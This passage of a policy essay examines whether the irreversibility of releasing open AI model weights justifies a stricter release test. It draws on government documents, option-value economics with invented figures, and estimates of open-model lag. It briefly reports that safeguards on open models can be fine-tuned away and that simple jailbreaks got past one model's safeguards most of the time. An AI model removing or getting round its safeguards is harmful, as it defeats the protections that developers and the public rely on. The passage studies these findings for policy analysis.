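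The protesters also went further than Seger and colleagues, who had not called any existing model too risky to publish. They did refer to future, "even more advanced models", for which the argument is strongest, but they also used "fundamentally unsafe" to describe models that Amodei had just told the Senate posed limited risks.

beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, which reproduces part of a report by IEEE Spectrum, sets the protest against the opposing view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Outsiders may be better able to trust a model they can inspect, and its developer may still be unable to withdraw it.

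### The wording at Bletchley

The UK government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The documents around it contain some of the clearest official statements that releasing model weights cannot be undone.

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, was a menu of practices for companies at the frontier. The UK Government's *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. After the first day, officials published the chairs' notes on the discussions as the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Each document pairs its statement about irreversibility with a point in favour of openness:

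| Document | On undoing a release | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of company practices | "the inability of recalling an open-sourced model" | The benefits for researchers may in some cases outweigh the risks |
| Discussion paper | Open release makes a model "permanently available", while "API access is reversible" | Open release is essential for innovation and for wider research, including on safety |
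| Chairs' notes | It is "impossible to withdraw" a dangerous open model once released | Open models help transparency and research, and the balance needs open discussion |

The menu of practices gives the most specific advice. It classes open-sourcing as "irreversible deployment" and recommends that companies deploy a model in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm while they can still limit it. Seger and colleagues had recommended the same form of staged release.

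The advice also says that outside evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model and examine a version without safeguards, because otherwise they cannot fully assess what would happen if the weights spread. They should normally do this without downloading the model, since every extra copy could leak. A company that followed this advice would learn more about the risks of publishing a model before doing so. Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on emerging processes* summarises a part of the paper on misuse, in which officials observed that an API gives a developer many more ways to respond than a public release does.

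The discussion paper says that "API access is reversible", but it also says that an API may take less skill to use than downloaded weights, which could make misuse easier. Outsiders can also extract some of a hosted model's abilities, as Stanford's researchers did with Alpaca, which would have survived if OpenAI had closed its API. The expert reviewers included Bengio, who wanted fewer releases, and Arvind Narayanan, who had opposed licensing. The government said that the reviewers had only commented on the paper and did not necessarily agree with it.

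None of the three documents was government policy, and none recommended a ban on publishing weights. In their note on the scientists' session, the chairs asked participants to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly". The Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union, did not mention open models.

### A category in an executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. One section concerns "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". Under the order, a dual-use model has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

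The phrase "widely available" avoids the dispute over the meaning of "open-source". It covers any model whose weights people can get, whether the developer published them or they were leaked, and regardless of the licence.

Biden wrote that public weights could bring substantial benefits for innovation, but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model", the only example of a risk he gave. He did not mention that a developer cannot recall the weights, though the order's drafters may have taken this for granted. The order therefore created a separate category for public weights without using the argument that researchers had given for treating their release as a separate decision.

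The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of release and on possible rules, but it did not restrict release. The NTIA carried out this task. Another section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who possessed the weights and how they protected them from theft. This information is mostly irrelevant when anyone can download the weights, which is a practical reason to put such models in a separate category.

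The NTIA introduced irreversibility into the process as an open question in its February 2024 call for comments. The agency asked whether there were ways to regain control of weights that had, accidentally or deliberately, become widely available, what such methods cost and how reliable they were.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open models organised in the same months. On 21 September 2023, eight days before the protest at Meta, researchers at Princeton and Stanford held an online workshop on responsible and open foundation models. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, gave the keynote. Other speakers included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of the code-sharing site GitHub. Participants mostly discussed how developers could release models responsibly and how policy could support them, a focus that presupposes that release is often worthwhile.

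Several of the organisers, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, later wrote the 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models. In it, they accept that release is irreversible but question how much risk it adds.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October, the day before the summit. Its more than 70 first signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can misuse them, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer.

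The signatories wanted openness so that independent researchers could study harms, regulators could monitor large systems, and new companies could enter the market. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They did not discuss whether a developer can take back a release, and their argument does not depend on releases being reversible. If scrutiny prevents more harm than misuse causes, a permanent release is better than a temporary one, because the scrutiny continues along with the misuse.

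The statement's weak point is that it does not address what happens if outsiders find a serious flaw and users refuse the fix. The protesters and the Senate witnesses also had no good measure of how often flaws in public models cause harm that hosting would have prevented. Both sides relied on judgment because hardly any evidence existed in 2023.

### From premise to policy

The NTIA answered Biden's order in July 2024. It recommended monitoring the risks of releasing weights while preparing to act, rather than restricting releases or promoting openness without special precautions. It judged that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It credited public weights with bringing more people into AI development and letting users work with a model without sending their data to its provider.

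The agency mostly accepted that releasing model weights cannot be undone, though it thought legal requests might have some effect on very large models. It still recommended against restrictions. Readers who expect severe harm soon will find this too relaxed, because by the time monitoring reveals a danger in a public model, restrictions can stop only later releases.

The NTIA's partial answer was that officials could study closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, for early warning and track how far behind open models were. How well this works depends on the length of the gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials need nine months to confirm a danger and bring in a rule. If open models trail by a year, the rule takes effect three months before the first dangerous weights are released. If they trail by six months, it takes effect three months after, when nobody can recall those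 weights. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* likewise expected open models to keep improving behind the frontier, but that is reassuring only if governments use the time to act.

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a rule imposing export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and closed models less capable than the best open one. Controlling a closed model does little good when foreigners can download a better one. In May 2025, under President Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

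Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. This ended the instructions on which the government's work had rested, but it lifted no ban on releasing weights, because the order had never contained one. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, his administration went further and encouraged open models. It wrote that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that government should create a supportive environment for those who do. It valued open models partly because companies can use them without depending on a provider and because American models could become global standards.

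The independence that the administration praised in open models comes partly from the fact that they cannot be recalled, though the passage on these models does not discuss the danger of this.

The British government has continued to study the risk through its AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. The report recommends research into stronger safeguards and into tracing models after release. Outside government, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* accepts that released models "cannot be contained" but rejects a simple choice between open and closed. It proposes tiers of access that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated safety.

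The closest thing to an agreed international wording is in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The project began at Bletchley, where, according to the UK Government, 30 nations agreed to support an independent scientific report on advanced AI. The 2026 edition's summary of open-weight models describes significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with fewer resources. It also warns that these models "cannot be recalled once released", that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can endorse this warning and still encourage developers to publish their weights.

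## Does irreversibility by itself justify a stricter test for releasing weights?

Governments agreed that nobody can recall published weights but disagreed about what to do. Their disagreement is reasonable, because irreversibility by itself does not justify a stricter test. It justifies one only if the model has a real chance of being dangerous, waiting would help reveal the danger, and nobody else is about to publish an equivalent model. Economists worked out most of this reasoning in the 1970s while studying wilderness preservation.

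### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop land that nobody can restore. Building on a wild valley destroys it for good, while preserving it leaves the option to build later. Suppose people will gradually learn how much they will value the valley in 30 years. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too readily, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on what people learn. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

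Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, and it can make waiting the better choice even when building at once would do more good than harm on average. But it requires uncertainty and a chance to learn as well as irreversibility. If a planner already knows everything about the valley, or will never know more, waiting provides no new information.

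Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". Some knowledge about AI models arrives this way, for example when researchers invent better tests. Other knowledge may come only from publishing the weights and seeing what people do with them. That is a reason to publish some models, but what a developer learns by publishing comes too late for the model it has published and can guide only later decisions.

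*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the irreversibility effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Someone who urgently needs a model this year may reasonably give little weight to a better-informed decision next year.

It is unclear how much the AI papers of 2019 to 2023 drew on this work. Seger and colleagues cite no source where they write that a release has no "undo" function, and Shevlane framed the problem using the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from the study of technology. But the reasoning in the AI papers is similar enough to the economists' that we can use the economists' version to check it.

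### An example with invented figures

Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 units a year for five years. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does 40 units of harm a year, for a net loss of 30. If the developer waits a year it will learn which is true, but nobody benefits from the model in the meantime. The developer has three possible plans:

| Plan | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
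|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way to withdraw | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × (10 − 40) = −150 | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = **10** |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 | 0.8 × 40 = **32** |
| Publish now, withdraw after a year if dangerous | 5 × 10 = 50 | 1 × (10 − 40) = −30 | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = **34** |

Publishing at once yields 34 if the developer can withdraw the model later and 10 if it cannot, while waiting yields 32 either way. The developer should therefore publish at once in the first case and wait in the second. The benefits, the harm and the odds are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the best choice.

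In the example, if the chance of danger is *p*, publishing permanently is worth 50 − 200*p*, publishing with a way to withdraw is worth 50 − 80*p*, and waiting is worth 40 − 40*p*. A developer that can withdraw the model should therefore publish at once if the chance of danger is below 25%, while one that can't should use a stricter limit of 6.25%.

Now suppose the developer learns nothing during the year of waiting. It faces the same odds as before with only four years of use left, so publishing then is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 120 = 8. Publishing at once is worth 10 and is therefore the better choice, although it is as irreversible as ever. The quasi-option value is the difference between 32 and 8, or 24 units.

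If the year of testing exposes a dangerous model with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 8 + 24*d*. This exceeds 10 when *d* is above one in twelve, so even rather poor tests can justify a delay when the possible harm is this large.

However, the developer must be prepared to act on the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The delay had option value if some finding would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. If Z.ai would have published them regardless, the delay had no option value, though it could still have helped the partners prepare.

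Waiting also loses its value if somebody else publishes an equal model. Suppose another group is certain to do so after a year. The developer will know by then whether its own model is dangerous, but the public will get one like it either way, so waiting is again worth 8. If the probability of such a release is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 32 + *q* × 8, or 32 − 24*q*. Waiting is better than publishing at once if *q* is below 22/24, or about 0.92.

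In this example, the case for waiting therefore holds even if the developer is quite unsure what rivals will do. Howard and Anandkumar were right in 2019 that others could copy GPT-2, but the mere possibility of a copy does not defeat that case. *q* matters only if the model is dangerous, since the developer would publish a safe one itself. So *q* should be the probability that somebody else publishes an equal model despite the danger. That is lower than the probability that somebody builds one, provided some of the other builders find the danger and hold back.

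### How much of the harm is new?

Kapoor and colleagues would question the figure of 40 units because they focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, older software or hosted models. If the release adds *h* units of harm a year when the model is dangerous, publishing at once is worth 50 − *h*, and waiting is worth 32 as long as *h* is above 10. Publishing at once is therefore better if *h* is below 18. If people would cause 25 of the 40 units of harm with existing tools anyway, *h* is 15 and the developer should publish at once, even though it can never take the model back.

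To estimate the added risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to take six steps: describe the threat and who would carry it out, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They judged the incomplete studies insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

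"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk-assessment steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. In early 2024, it judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an image model to a particular person, share the adapted model, and run it on a phone. Nobody can recall released weights in either case, so irreversibility cannot explain the difference.

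Any sensible test must consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, but that risk can change after a release that cannot be undone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts the comparison with existing tools but warns that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow, partly because people continue to fine-tune the model. It proposes that certain changes should trigger a new evaluation.

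Developments in hacking show how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against hosted Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they made the comparison between an open model and a hosted alternative that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. Their findings do not make the 2024 judgment wrong about the models of 2024, whose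 capabilities have not increased.

Small additions can also build up over a series of releases, as with the stages of GPT-2. Nobody can recall the earlier models, so the baseline for judging each new release can only rise.

The deeper disagreement is about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues treat a lack of evidence as a reason not to claim that open models have raised the risk. Someone who reasons from option value treats it as a reason to wait, if better evidence is on its way. They can both be right, because what studies have shown is a separate question from when to act. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not cover unforeseen dangers, weigh risks against benefits, or account for what would be lost by not releasing.

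### The price of delay

In the example, waiting means losing the first year of benefits. Suppose that year would bring *b* units instead of 10, while everything else stays the same. Publishing at once is then worth *b* units, so waiting remains better unless *b* is more than 32, over three times the usual amount. This could happen if, say, researchers needed the model during an epidemic.

A short useful life more easily weakens the case for waiting. If better models will replace this one after *N* years, ending both its benefits and its harms, publishing at once is worth 2*N* and waiting a year is worth 8(*N* − 1). Publishing at once is therefore better if the model will be in use for less than 16 months.

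Defenders of withholding can reply that people could still use the model while the weights stay private. If the developer hosts it for the year, and users get half of the usual benefit without the harm, the value of waiting rises from 32 to 37. This exceeds the value of a release the developer could withdraw, because hosting here also prevents the first year's harm. Assuming no harm is generous, since people also misuse hosted models.

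*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, acknowledges that some benefits, such as private use and lasting access to one version, require the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. The farmers could not use a hosted model in a field with no connection. But a model small enough for a phone is far from the frontier, and a stricter test for highly capable models could exempt it.

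### Closed models can also cause lasting change

In the example, a developer that waits can always publish later, but the world may have changed by then. If a few companies control the best models for long enough, they may gain customers, skilled staff and political influence, and publishing weights later will not necessarily undo this. Howard used this argument against licensing in 2023. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, makes a version of it, comparing the present with the time when one company tried to control access to the web.

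The economic theory supports the form of this objection. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Its example is spending on specialised equipment, such as fishing boats, that has no other use. Quasi-option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may not be the cautious one.

In the example, suppose that a year of withholding has a probability *e* of entrenching a dominant company, which would cause a lasting loss of 100 units. Waiting is then worth 32 − 100*e* and remains the better choice until *e* reaches 22%. A single developer that delays one model by a year is unlikely to entrench a dominant company, especially if it has strong competitors, but a rule that keeps every leading model closed year after year could well do so.

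So the objection is strongest against withholding weights with no end date, which Seger and colleagues' proposal allowed. Setting a date for a new decision would keep more options open by making later release more than a theoretical possibility.

Releasing weights is also only a partial remedy for concentrated power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people decide what a model should and should not do, and reduce reliance on any single model. But they doubt that open weights do much about the small number of companies that supply chips and computing power. Governments also have some ways to reverse market power, such as competition law. These are slow and uncertain, and a powerful company may be able to resist them, but no government has a comparable way to collect every copy of a model.

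### How many months does withholding buy?

In the example, the value of waiting depends heavily on how soon someone else publishes an equal model. Several groups now measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted back to the first closed model that had matched an open one's score. *How far behind are open models?*, also from 2026, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Mozilla estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by using the length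 of the tasks that models can complete. AISI tested hacking skills on short tasks and on simulated company networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a later result from Epoch's index of such skills.

| Source and date | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
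| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |

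CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found similar results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking.

The true lag may be somewhat longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. The figures also come from a period when those companies mostly kept their best weights private. If the companies had published those weights, other developers could have built on them, and the lag would be a poor measure of how long competitors need to catch up by themselves.

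Still, every estimate in the table is shorter than a year. Suppose that in the example somebody else publishes an equal model after six months, whether or not it is dangerous. If the developer waits a year, people then have the model for four and a half years instead of five. At an average net gain of 2 units a year, waiting is worth 9 units and publishing at once is worth 10. By that calculation, a developer acting alone gains nothing from withholding a model its rivals will soon match.

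The calculation treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, which can become self-fulfilling. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, all of them lose the option value they could have kept by waiting together. This is a reason for a common standard, but the standard would have to be international. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The best open-weight model that December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese, so a ban on American releases would have left it available to everyone, including Americans.

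A few months can still matter if defenders use them. Suppose that six months of work with a dangerous model would let defenders halve its yearly harm, from 40 units to 20. If they get early access while the public waits six months for the rival model, withholding is worth 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 45 = 27, three times as much as before. But defenders could also work with a published model. If they achieved the same result in the six months after release, publishing at once would be worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 60 = 28. The two values are close because delay prevents half a year of severe harm in the dangerous case but gives up half a year of benefits in the safe one. If hosting the model gave users 70% of the usual benefit during those six months, without the harm, withholding would be worth 30.5, more than publishing at once.

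Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* reports the company's estimate that Mythos was six to 18 months ahead of open models. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar ability "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index, against 165 for Mythos, though some scores on that index rest on only a few tests. The head start was therefore near or below the bottom of Anthropic's range.

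In that time the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Withholding a model for a month is therefore most useful to defenders who can get their fixes onto users' machines within that month.
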